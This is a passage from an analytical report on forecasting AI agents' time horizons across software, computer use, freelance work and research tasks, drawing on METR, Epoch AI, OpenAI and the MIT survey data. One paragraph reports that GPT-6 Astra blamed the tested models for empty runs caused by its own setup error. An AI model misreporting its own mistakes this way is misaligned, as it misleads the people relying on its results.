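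### How the threshold moves the date

The delay from a higher threshold is the number of doublings between the two horizons, multiplied by the doubling time. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months and the older one of seven months give the following delays compared with a forecast based on the 50% horizon:

| Curve | 80%, D = 3.6 months | 80%, D = 7 months | 99%, D = 3.6 months | 99%, D = 7 months |
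| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard rate | 6 months | 11 months | 22 months | 43 months |
| Logistic, slope 2 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 10 months | 19 months | 37 months | 71 months |
| Logistic, slope 1.08 | 15 months | 30 months | 51 months | 99 months |

A reliability threshold below 50% brings the forecast date forward. If a perfect check takes a quarter of the time needed to do the work, the threshold is 25%. On the logistic curve with slope 2, the 25% horizon is three and a half times as long as the 50% horizon, so AI would reach the task about 7 months earlier on the faster trend and 13 months earlier on the slower one.

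In the MIT survey, success rates change little with task length, so requiring high reliability means a much longer wait. The best models gave sufficient answers to about 70% of 90-minute tasks in the third quarter of 2025. At the rate of progress Mertens and colleagues estimate, reaching 99% would take another nine years. Splitting the work into shorter tasks would hardly help, since making tasks ten times shorter raises success by only about six percentage points. The researchers also calculate that the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years on tasks of five minutes to 24 hours, and every 2.3 to 3.1 years when an answer had to be as good as an average worker's.

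These delays may change from year to year. With GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 between the 50% and 80% horizons, requiring 80% reliability adds a delay of 9 months on the faster trend and 17 on the slower one. With the first estimates for Opus 4.6, the delays are 14 and 27 months. If companies train their agents mainly to finish longer tasks, the 50% horizon could keep growing faster than the 80% horizon.

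The delay also depends on which task lengths the agent can't yet handle reliably. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent that reaches 99% on two-minute tasks might reach it on 30-minute tasks soon afterward. Under the usual formula, that step is 3.9 doublings, or 14 to 27 months. Two of the four 99% horizons in the earlier table fall between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small improvement in an agent could lengthen them greatly. Beyond 30 minutes, tasks get harder with length again, and growth in the 99% horizon would slow.

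Employers can lower the success rate they need from an AI by checking its work better. In the example with the $20,000 mistake, catching 99% of failures instead of 90% lowers the required rate from 93% to 62%. On the logistic curve with slope 2, an AI would then reach the required rate 13 months sooner if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and two years sooner if it doubles every seven months.

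## Whether the trend carries over from software to other work

Strictly, forecasts that start from METR's 27-hour horizon apply only to tasks like METR's. To predict when AI can do a task in nursing, law or graphic design, a forecaster needs to know both how long AI's horizon is in that kind of work and how fast it is growing, because a field can match software on one and be far behind on the other.

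If the horizon in another field is shorter than in software but grows equally fast, every forecast date is later by the same number of months. If it grows more slowly, the delay increases with the length of the task. The table shows how much later than software three hypothetical fields would reach each length, if the software horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months.

| Imaginary field | 40-hour task | 160-hour task | 1,000-hour task |
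| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon 30 times shorter, same growth | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Same horizon, doubling half as often | 2 months | 9 months | 19 months |
| Horizon 30 times shorter, doubling half as often | 37 months | 45 months | 54 months |

### Nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared software with several other fields. Timing people and running agents in each field would have been expensive, so METR used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores and a way to estimate how long the tasks take people.

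For some benchmarks, METR had scores for individual tasks or for groups of easier and harder tasks, so it could fit a curve of success rate against task duration. For others, it had only each model's overall score, so it assumed the curve had a slope of about 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

On a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of 1-, 4- and 16-minute tasks, an agent that completes 40% of the tasks has a horizon of about 2.2 minutes if the slope is 0.6 and 2.6 minutes if it is 1.2. The assumed slope hardly matters in this case. But if the agent completes 95%, its horizon is more than three hours with a slope of 0.6 and about 47 minutes with a slope of 1.2, although no task takes longer than 16 minutes. The method therefore works best when a model's horizon is close to the typical length of the tasks. On METR's own tasks,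 it usually gave horizons within 25% of the original estimates and was never off by a factor of two or more.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, contest math, software and competitive programming | 50–200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
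| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Software was therefore not unusual among tasks done mainly by reasoning. Computer use was about two years behind software but improving at a similar rate, as in the first row of the table of imaginary fields. Self-driving improved much more slowly. At that rate, its horizon would take five and a half years to grow tenfold, compared with one year for software at its recent pace. METR didn't calculate a horizon for video questions because longer footage barely made them harder.

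The human times behind these results vary in quality. METR had timed people on most of its own tasks, but for one set of contest questions it estimated the times from the exam's format of 15 questions in 180 minutes, assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For another math benchmark, Kwa attempted practice questions. METR based the times for OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, on the lengths of demonstrations, and raised them to allow for the 28% of tasks that people failed. METR warns that the estimated growth is fairly sensitive to such choices, and that OSWorld's result is especially uncertain.

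Growth wasn't clearly slower than exponential in any field, but METR looked at few fields in which AI started with a short horizon. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. Benchmark creators may also prefer subjects where they expect progress soon. The study is good evidence that fast growth extends beyond METR's software tasks, but weak evidence about work that no benchmark covers.

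AI has since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a newer test, OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, but converting the scores into time horizons would require knowing how long the tasks take people. If the computer-use horizon were still 40 to 100 times shorter than the software horizon, a software horizon of 27 hours would correspond to a computer-use horizon of 16 to 40 minutes.

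Another recent test shows that the best model at software need not be the best at other work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, and they criticize other benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy. This choice makes sense for comparing expensive models, but it leaves out industries such as government and real estate, which a forecast for all occupations has to include.

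### Messier tasks and stricter judges

Kwa and colleagues looked for a similar difference within METR's tasks. They rated the longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as whether mistakes are irreversible, whether the environment changes on its own, and whether the agent has to coordinate with others in real time. Models released up to early 2025 did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted, but performance improved about equally fast on messier and cleaner tasks.

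However, the tasks had an average of only 3.2 of the 16 messiness features, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Their result supports a fixed delay for slightly messy work, but applying it to work in a hospital ward or a negotiation means extrapolating well beyond the data.

Whether an AI's work counts as successful can depend as much on how it is judged as on the work itself. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because the code was poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

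A fixed correction to the time horizon can't account for maintainers rejecting changes that pass the tests. Suppose they reject half of all passing changes, however long the task. An agent that passed every test would still succeed only 50% of the time, and to do better it would have to learn what else maintainers want. How much the rejections cost an employer also depends on how long the changes take to repair, which accept-or-reject decisions don't measure.

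METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgment and give the agent no quick feedback. One was designing AI evaluations, and another, according to Newsroom America, was scoring philosophical arguments, where models did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks and are improving on the tasks that are hard to score. Models succeeded less often on tasks that cost more than others of the same length. If a high cost reflects scarce expertise, forecasts based on length alone will be too early for the work of highly paid specialists.

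These results show lower performance on judgment tasks but don't measure how fast that performance is improving. METR rated the newest evaluation designs higher than those of a year earlier, but such ratings can't be converted into a doubling time. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

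OpenAI has a more direct record of how agents do on work that people needed done. The Rundown AI reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without human help doubled to 46% between March and October 2026, and that it rose even faster for longer tasks.

Some of this could come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate. Udinmwen reports that agents succeed on 79% of checks of training runs but only 25% of tasks involving complex inference code. If researchers had delegated only complex inference code in March, and checks had then grown to 39% of the tasks they delegated, average success would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

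The bias can also go the other way, because the success rate will understate the improvement if people give agents harder work as they come to trust them. In its September report, OpenAI says that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Giving old and new agents the same sample of past requests would separate improvements in the agents from changes in the requests.

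In the September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. An automatic classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents wrote. So even these figures mostly cover the parts of research that are easiest to delegate and check.

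Naam also relies on OpenAI's data to argue that real work is falling further behind METR's tasks. One objection Naam responds to is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, whereas METR can remove broken tasks from its set.

Impossible requests would shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but on only 59% to reach 50%. This could explain part of the gap at a high reliability threshold. It would explain a widening gap only if impossible requests became more common or the agents' success rate came closer to the highest rate possible.

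### Paid work outside software

OpenAI's researchers still spend much of their time on code. For other occupations, the results depend heavily on how completely the test prepares the work for the AI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts by early 2026 on GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional deliverables. On the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects, the best agent still succeeded on only 16.1% in July.

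The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and more visual work, and its reviewers judge the results as a client would. According to a reader's comment on Epoch AI's later tests, 45.6% of failures on the index came from work below a professional standard, and another 35.7% from incomplete or malformed deliverables. Those figures date from when the best agent completed 2.5% of projects, and the mix of failures may have changed since.

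Anson Ho's own job at Epoch AI provides a small but detailed comparison. In February 2026, Ho gave AI three tasks from it and estimated when AI would have an even chance of doing each one well enough to use:

| Task | What AI did in February 2026 | Even chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Made a working site with wrong results and missing features | Late 2027 |
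| Publish a finished article on two websites | Copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Left so many errors after two rounds of comments that Ho would have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |

Publishing the article takes Ho about two hours, and rebuilding the website would take someone familiar with the model several days. A forecast based only on task length would put publishing first. Ho put publishing later because it requires clicking through several programs, and AI's horizon was far shorter for that kind of work. For the article itself, Epoch AI had no trend to extrapolate, so Ho relied on intuition.

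These forecasts are Ho's alone and cover only three tasks, which he chose because they seemed hard for AI. By October, Hong and colleagues had tested newer models on a wider range of Epoch AI's work. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It reported this as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own setup. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart.

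In November, Hong gave Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% on real work, measured against the standard for employees, although the two models were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

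### Comparing rates of progress

Most of these tests don't yield a time horizon, but their success rates can still show how fast AI is improving. On a logistic curve, steady progress raises the log-odds of success by a constant amount each year. For METR's tasks, that amount is the curve's slope times the horizon's yearly growth. A typical agent's log-odds fall by about 2 for each tenfold increase in task length, so if the horizon grows tenfold in a year, the log-odds on a task of fixed length rise by about 2.

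| Work | Change in success rate | Rise in log-odds per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's tasks, horizon doubling every 7 months | Calculated from the trend | 1.0 |
| METR's tasks, horizon doubling every 3.6 months | Calculated from the trend | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 2–4 hours | 23% to 46%, March–October 2026 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 4–8 hours | 13% to 35%, March–October 2026 | 2.2 |
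| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 16.1%, October 2025–July 2026 | About 3 |
| Written tasks in the MIT FutureTech survey | Estimated from 2024–2025 results | 0.4 |

By this rough measure, AI has improved on freelance projects and delegated research about as fast as on METR's tasks, or faster. This is some of the best evidence that the growth rate carries over to other work, even though the length of tasks AI can complete does not. Better agent programs account for some of the gain on freelance projects, and changes in what people delegate may account for some of the gain on OpenAI's delegated research.

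The MIT survey shows much slower progress. It covers an earlier period and tests single short answers, where models had less to gain from using tools and correcting their own mistakes. Its success rates differed only moderately between job families, from about 50% to 69% in those compared earlier, so occupation seems to matter less for written answers than for whole projects.

OpenAI's figures also fit Naam's finding of a widening gap better than they first appear to, because the table compares success rates below 50%, whereas Naam looks at the tasks agents complete 80% of the time. Agents could improve quickly on work they usually fail while becoming dependable much more slowly. If so, forecasts would need a smaller correction for work that someone checks than for work that nobody checks.

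### Why checkable work may run ahead

AI companies have reason to expect faster progress in software than in other work, because reinforcement learning depends on scoring a model's practice attempts. Testing a thousand attempts at a small program can take minutes and cost little. If an expert paid $100 an hour needed half an hour to judge each of a thousand business plans, one round of scoring would cost $50,000. The expert might also reward plans that merely sound convincing, and it could take a year to find out which plans work.

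The results so far fit this explanation. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and math, where companies have focused their training and a program can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test whose setup recent training hasn't focused on, though it had too little earlier data to rule it out. The Rundown AI reports that METR measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, and that these gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

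Companies also have a financial reason to focus on software. Ho estimates that the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs, with median pay of roughly $70,000. Measured by jobs times median pay, the market for software is about nine times as large as the market for writing.

Benchmarks also need tasks that are easy to score, so researchers tend to measure the same kind of work that companies can train on. METR says it doesn't know how much worse AI does on real tasks than on benchmarks, or whether it also improves more slowly on them. If most of the gain comes from practice on tasks that are easy to score, AI's performance on other work could fall further behind each year. If that practice also teaches general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, performance on other work should follow software after a delay.

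Some evidence suggests that the skills are general. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The improvement in evaluation design is another sign of general skills. But training models and designing evaluations are much closer to AI companies' own expertise than nursing or management is, so these examples are weak evidence of how far the skills extend.

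### How catching up would look

The clearest sign that another field is catching up with software would be a shrinking delay, in months, between AI reaching a given horizon in software and reaching the same horizon in that field. To measure the delay, researchers would need to time people on the other field's tasks, keep those tasks fixed from year to year, and have experts judge the results without knowing who produced them. A rising success rate in the other field wouldn't be enough on its own, because AI would also be improving at software tasks.

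Results from the Remote Labor Index could partly settle this question fairly soon. In July 2026 the best agent completed 16.1% of the index's projects. It would complete half of them by early 2027 if its log-odds of success kept rising by 3 a year, by about May 2027 at the rate for METR's tasks, and by mid-2030 at the MIT survey's rate. A score still below 25% in mid-2027 would therefore be strong evidence that progress on software had stopped carrying over to freelance work.

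Changes in what employers ask people to do would also be useful evidence. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Charts are fairly easy to check at a glance, so if Epoch AI had to drop research planning for the same reason, that would be much clearer evidence that AI was catching up on work without an automatic test.

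## Whether length is the right measure of difficulty

Forecasting from task length works only if AI is more likely to fail at tasks that take people longer. The relationship between length and failure also has to be similar across different kinds of work, because otherwise a curve fitted to programming tasks can't predict when AI will be able to do a nurse's or a lawyer's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian call these conditions predictiveness and comparability.

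The MIT FutureTech survey of short written answers gives reason to doubt that task length is comparable across job families. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by similar amounts in most families, but that length affected success much more in some than in others. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.41 a year in every family, the average rate for the best models, making a task ten times longer would delay AI reaching any given success rate by 10 months in architecture and engineering, about four months in education, and less than two months among healthcare practitioners. The healthcare estimate is uncertain enough that the delay there could be zero.

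### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by estimating difficulty from the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, which belong to 79 families of similar tasks.

Their main tool was item-response theory, the method from educational testing that METR had adapted. METR had set each task's difficulty in advance from its length, but Nguyen and Fithian estimated it together with the AIs' abilities:

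log-odds of success = a − b × d

d = f(log t) + family + task

Here a is the AI's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and b is the same for all AIs. The function f gives the usual difficulty of tasks that take a person time t. The other two terms allow a family of tasks, or a single task, to be easier or harder than is usual for its length. METR's formula leaves out these terms and makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and require only that it never goes down as tasks get longer.

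The fitted curve, a spline, is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so on METR's tasks a 30-minute task is about as hard for AI as a 2-minute one. When fitted to four-fifths of the task families and used to predict results for the rest, the curve did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the curve puts some of their horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the curve and the straight line give nearly the same results, so the flat stretch has little effect on forecasts that start from today's horizons.

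The model also estimates each AI's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the model's own horizons do. METR's graph therefore seems to be a good record of how AI ability has grown, even where it is wrong about the length of task an AI can complete. But forecasters still need an accurate conversion to minutes and hours to compare AI with jobs.

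The flat stretch may come from METR's choice of tasks. METR (2026) says that with so few tasks, the results depend heavily on which kinds happen to be common at each length. But each occupation also has its own mix of tasks, so its curve could be flat or steep at other lengths.

Even on METR's tasks, length leaves much of an AI's success or failure unexplained. When an AI attempts the same task several times, the runs all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the AI's ability, the task's length and chance, so some tasks must suit an AI much better than others of the same length.

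Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that ignoring this variation makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. A tenfold correction looks too large, because Nguyen and Fithian's model allows for the same kind of variation and its curves for the strongest AIs nearly match METR's. METR also tried other reasonable curves for recent models, and these made the 80% horizon up to twice as long.

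### Two very different slopes

When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated METR's original data, they got a slope four times as steep as in their own survey.

| | METR's tasks | MIT survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in log-odds if a task is ten times longer | −1.08 | −0.27 |
| Effect on the success rate | 50% falls to about 25% | 60% falls to about 53% |
| Chance that the longer task is the one AI failed, if it completed only one of two and one is 50 times longer | 86% | 61% |

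The last row is calculated from the slopes. In the survey, a task at the 10th percentile of length takes 30 minutes and one at the 90th takes 25 hours, which is 50 times as long. If AI failed only one of two such tasks, guessing that it was the longer one would be right just 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The trend in the survey is still real. When Mertens and colleagues grouped the tasks into ten ranges of length, length explained 91% of the variation in average success between the groups, but it explained hardly any of the variation between individual answers.

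METR's very short tasks, which AI almost always gets right, don't explain the difference in slopes, because leaving out the shortest ones only changed METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99. The flat stretch doesn't explain it either, because most tasks in the survey take between one and ten hours, and METR's tasks get harder with length in that range.

Combining weak and strong models in one curve doesn't explain the gap either. Combining them made little difference in the survey, where the slope was −0.25 after adjusting for differences between models and −0.31 for the best models. It flattened METR's curve much more, since the slope for a typical single agent is about −2. Comparing single models therefore widens the gap between the studies from fourfold to more than sixfold.

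METR also found that using one slope for all its agents predicted their results on unseen tasks better than giving each agent its own. Differences in slope between agents may therefore be mostly noise, and that noise may explain part of the unusually wide gap between Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons.

Errors in the reported times are a more serious possibility. If raters say that some one-hour tasks take ten hours, AI's successes on them count as successes on long tasks, which flattens the curve. Mertens and colleagues started with METR's slope and added random errors to their raters' times. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached 5.5-fold, which they consider implausibly large. METR's measurements of its own errors imply a median error of about 1.7-fold for one baseliner's time and twofold for a researcher's estimate.

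But the errors probably wouldn't have to be as large as 5.5-fold. The simulation treats the raters' times as exact before adding errors, although those times already contain the raters' mistakes. Errors would reduce the slope to a quarter of its true value if they made up about three-quarters of the variation in the logarithms of the reported times. Given how much those times vary, that would take a median error of about 2.4-fold. If the raters were as accurate as METR's researchers, a true slope of about −0.5 would appear as −0.27. That would explain some of the gap but leave METR's slope about twice as steep.

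Careless raters don't seem to be the cause, since raters who passed all four attention checks produced almost the same slope as those who failed one. But even careful raters can misjudge how long a task takes. Timing a sample of the survey's tasks would show how large these errors are.

The remaining explanation is that the tasks differ in kind, which Mertens and colleagues consider potentially more important. Subject matter alone can't explain the gap, because computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of −0.29 in the survey, about the same as the average. The form of the work may matter more. METR's agents have to carry out a series of actions and pass an automatic test, whereas the survey's models wrote one short answer for a person to judge.

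The kind of task also matters among METR's long tasks. On four machine-learning research problems that each take eight hours, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in none to half of its runs, depending on the problem, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% on each. When METR left out all publicly available tasks, including these four, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. The four problems are optimization problems, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at, and a few tasks that suit a model can add hours to its horizon.

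### Why a doubling time means little on a flat curve

A doubling time doesn't show how quickly AI is getting better at a task unless we also know the slope:

yearly gain in log-odds = b × log₁₀(2) × 12 / D

Here b is how much the log-odds fall when a task is ten times longer, and D is the doubling time in months. The horizon doubles 12/D times a year, and each doubling is log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, of a tenfold increase.

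The horizon doubles faster in the survey than in METR's data, but success on any given task improves much more slowly. The survey's slope of 0.27 and doubling time of 2.7 months give a yearly gain of 0.36 in log-odds, which raises a 60% success rate by about 8 percentage points. METR's slope of 1.08 and doubling time of 3.6 months give a gain of 1.08, which raises a 50% success rate to about 75%. With a slope of about 2, which is typical for a single agent, the 50% rate would rise to 88%.

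On an even flatter curve, the doubling time can be very short when success rates have barely changed. If b is 0.05 and success on a task rises from 60% to 62.4% in a year, the horizon would double every 1.8 months.

The survey's stricter quality standards have a milder version of this problem:

| Standard for the answer | Doubling time | Time for the failure rate to halve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
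| As good as an average worker's | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| Better than an average worker's | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

Judging by doubling times, AI is improving fastest at producing better work than people do, but its failure rate is also falling most slowly there. The comparison exaggerates this contrast, because a failure rate takes longer to halve when most answers still fail. To predict when AI will be dependable, forecasters should still use the change in success rates, as Mertens and colleagues recommend.

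### The chess example

A horizon measured in one field can be a misleading guide to what AI can do in others. According to Epoch AI, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu argues that the same method, applied to chess, would have given AI systems horizons of hours or days by the early 1990s, and would give modern systems horizons of decades. Yet the chess programs couldn't do even an hour of office work.

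Half a century of progress in computer chess would have been very little help in predicting when AI could draft a contract. Chess programs had entered the range of human ability by 1957 at the latest, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2006 the top machine rating was higher than the top human rating.

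Epoch AI calls Besiroglu's conversion from chess ratings to hours speculative but thinks the broader point holds. Some researchers once saw chess as a good stand-in for general intelligence, and Epoch AI asks whether the current focus on self-contained software tasks is the same mistake.

METR doesn't seem to have answered the chess example directly. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR as hoping for a measure that could compare roughly any AI on roughly any task in units of human time. METR's stated position is narrower. It says that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude and that the measure doesn't work for every set of tasks, which concedes that a horizon in one field can't be applied directly to another.

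A stronger reply is that a chess program could only play chess, whereas one language model can write code, summarize a contract and plan a lesson. Progress on one of these tasks is therefore better evidence about the others than progress in chess was about other tasks. How much better has to be measured, and the different slopes in METR's data and the MIT survey are a reason for caution.

Some tasks have no fixed length until someone decides how good the result must be. A chess player can choose a move in ten seconds, or think for an hour and probably find a better one. Fixing a bug has a more natural end, but many office tasks are closer to chess. A market report, for example, can take two hours or two weeks depending on the deadline.

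### What other measures predict

METR chose human time partly to separate the length of a task from the expertise it requires. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), David Rein, a co-author of the original horizon paper, said that ordinary benchmarks already cover expertise. But these benchmarks didn't explain why AI could solve olympiad math problems yet had trouble with errands like booking a flight. Rein hoped that time would be closer to the number of actions a task requires.

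The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that multiplying 67 and 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation might take equally long for people who know how, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein agreed that length explains only part of AI's successes and failures, and said METR was looking for other properties that would explain more.

Even within machine learning, tasks that take humans equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons* covers 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, each with five target scores. GPT-5 had a shorter time horizon for high scores than for low ones, which wouldn't happen if human time fully captured difficulty. The author suggests that a high score on one task may take a brilliant idea and little code, while a low score on another may take hours of routine coding, which suits AI much better. However, language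 models estimated all the human times, and the author's own estimates for three tasks were three to eight times shorter.

The following invented pairs of tasks take a person equally long. Each of the other measures predicts a difference that length doesn't.

| Measure | Probably easier for AI | Probably harder for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent steps | Write code for a settled design | Trace a fault where each fix reveals another |
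| Ease of checking | Make a program run faster | Design a course for new managers |
| Context needed | Summarize a contract in the file | Answer a client about last week's call |
| Cost of the labor | Enter a day's invoices | Give a day of specialist tax advice |

The number of dependent steps is the closest alternative to length, because compounding errors could explain why length predicts difficulty where it does. Filan described research by Cassidy Laidlaw on how well AI learns in simulated environments. The number of rounds of planning an idealized learner would need, starting from random behavior, predicted this well. Researchers can calculate this number without timing anyone, but only where a program can score every outcome, which rules out most jobs.

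The length of an AI's written reasoning gives a rougher count of the steps in a task. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. It measured each question by the time a human needs to answer it and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that OpenAI's o3-mini used to reason about it.

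| Measure of difficulty | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | 167–691 days |
| Reasoning tokens | About 1,500 tokens | 437 days | 341–571 days |

The token trend looks more precise, but its interval is too narrow because Redwood Research left out uncertainty in the token counts. Tokens also measure how much work a task is for one particular AI, so a forecaster would need to run that AI on every occupational task.

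Ease of checking predicts how fast AI will improve, because companies can train AI on work that a program can grade. By this measure, AI should be able to complete the program in the table before the course. But it is hard to agree on which tasks are easy to check or otherwise clean. Rein said a colleague wouldn't call any of METR's tasks messy, because they all have clear instructions and are scored automatically.

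If missing context is the obstacle, as it seems to be for much email, AI's success rate should jump as soon as someone supplies it, even if the model doesn't improve. Epoch AI uses context to explain why automating every one-second task wouldn't automate the whole economy. In principle, people could split all work into one-second pieces, but whoever did each piece would need to know about the rest.

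A task's cost to an employer might reflect scarce expertise that its length doesn't, which would fit METR's finding that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the more expensive ones. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and AI success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, and METR's Thomas Kwa said he didn't know why. Since the price of these jobs should roughly match the hours an engineer needs, the result is also evidence against length as a measure of difficulty, even in software, where it usually works best.

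The cost of running the AI predicts whether a company would use it, rather than whether it can do the task. In late 2025, METR let agents use about 8 million tokens per task. For the longer tasks, Rein thought this was at least ten times cheaper than hiring an expert, but expected cost to matter more as tasks got longer.

Combined indices measure the AI instead of the task. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item-response theory to put results from many benchmarks on one scale, so it covers more subjects than METR's tasks and can predict how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. But a score on the index doesn't correspond to any amount of work. To forecast a date from a score, a forecaster would need to know what score each occupational task requires, which would mean testing many AIs on those tasks. The index can also miss differences that matter at work, as it did with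 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own tasks.

Researchers could compare these measures by estimating each task's difficulty from AI results and checking which measure predicts it best. Nguyen and Fithian suggest using their graphs to test alternatives to human time in this way. The MIT survey would be a good place to start, because its raters reported how long each task took, how difficult it was, and how often they did it.

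## How far the trend can be extended

Every forecast date for a task longer than 27 hours assumes that the time horizon will keep growing. METR's naive extension of its trend reaches 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, in July 2027. A forecaster who relies on that date has to believe that METR measured the doubling time accurately and that whatever has made the horizon grow will continue to do so.

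### How well the doubling time is known

Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The dates below start from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026.

| Doubling time | 200-hour task | 1,000-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 months | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months | October 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4.9 months | January 2028 | January 2029 |

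If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, this report's projection reaches 200 hours about three months later than METR's extension of the trend. The two would agree if this report's projection started in early September, perhaps because the 27-hour model came out before METR's report. For a 1,000-hour task, the interval alone spans 15 months, and that range still assumes exponential growth.

Horizons have become harder to measure. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the faster doubling time a horizon would take 13 months to grow from the low end to the high end. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. When a model can do most of the longest tasks available, researchers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, which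 is why METR called readings above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

Small samples were also a problem at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions about AI's future from just 14 samples. It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours but had a horizon of 59 minutes. The model had failed every two-to-four-hour task, which lowered the whole curve.

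In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR examined how much the horizons depend on such modeling choices. He was writing after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty meant to prevent extreme slopes had made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Barry then tried other changes, which had large effects on Opus 4.6:

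| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

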